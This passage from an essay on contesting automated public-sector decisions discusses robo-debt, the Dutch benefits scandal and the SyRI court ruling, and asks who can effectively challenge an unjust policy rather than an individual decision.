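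| What went wrong | Check against the agency's own policy | Check against the law |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-debt: averaged income used to claim a debt | Compliant | Undetermined without fortnightly income, so no debt established |
| Dutch benefits: a year's allowance reclaimed over a small gap | Compliant | Compliant until October 2019, in breach after the court's change |
| Dutch benefits: nationality used to select people for investigation | Compliant if the policy allowed it | In breach, but only if someone checks the selection |

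### Who can challenge the policy

Dignum and colleagues partly answer this objection. They would let people argue that a decision is unfair or rests on the wrong norm, so the policy is open to challenge along with the decision.

An arbitrator can't settle such a challenge by applying the disputed policy, however, because that would test the policy against itself. The challenge needs a higher standard, such as a statute for a bank's policy, or a constitution or human rights treaty for a statute. Higher standards also tend to be vaguer. A program can compare two dates, but judges have to decide whether a law fairly balances catching fraud against protecting privacy.

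The refused applicant may not be the best person to bring a challenge, because the bank can end the dispute by giving her the loan before anyone rules on the policy. Something similar happened in Australia, where the government reduced an early challenger's debt to zero after she had gone to court. A challenge from a group is harder to end this way, and a regulator that has approved a policy can withdraw its approval.

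Employees may know about a problem before anyone else. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* treats whistleblowing as a form of contesting, which may happen inside or outside official channels. In 2017, a compliance officer wrote to the head of the department to warn that the robo-debt scheme was raising wrong debts. The scheme continued for more than two years after that, so a channel for warnings is of little use if only the people responsible for the policy receive them.

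Civil society organisations can also challenge a policy without waiting for a particular decision. From 2015 the Dutch government let municipalities use SyRI, a system that combined many kinds of official data to identify welfare recipients who might be committing fraud. Municipalities used it only in poor neighbourhoods. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had criticised its legal basis, but both houses of parliament approved it without debate. A coalition of organisations and individuals asked for documents, received only some, and sued the state in 2018. In February 2020 a court held that the rules behind SyRI were not binding because they conflicted with the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights.

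Individual appeals would have done little to hold the government accountable for its use of SyRI in Capelle aan den IJssel. Officials there did not pursue any of the leads that SyRI produced, so residents had no resulting decision to contest, even though the government had combined and searched their data.

If a law is unjust but violates no higher law, only the legislature can change it. Records of decisions can still help the people who want it changed. For example, if a statute let lenders refuse anyone over 50 and the checkers reported every refusal as compliant, the verdicts would not reveal a problem, but the recorded reasons would show how many people had been refused loans because of that rule.
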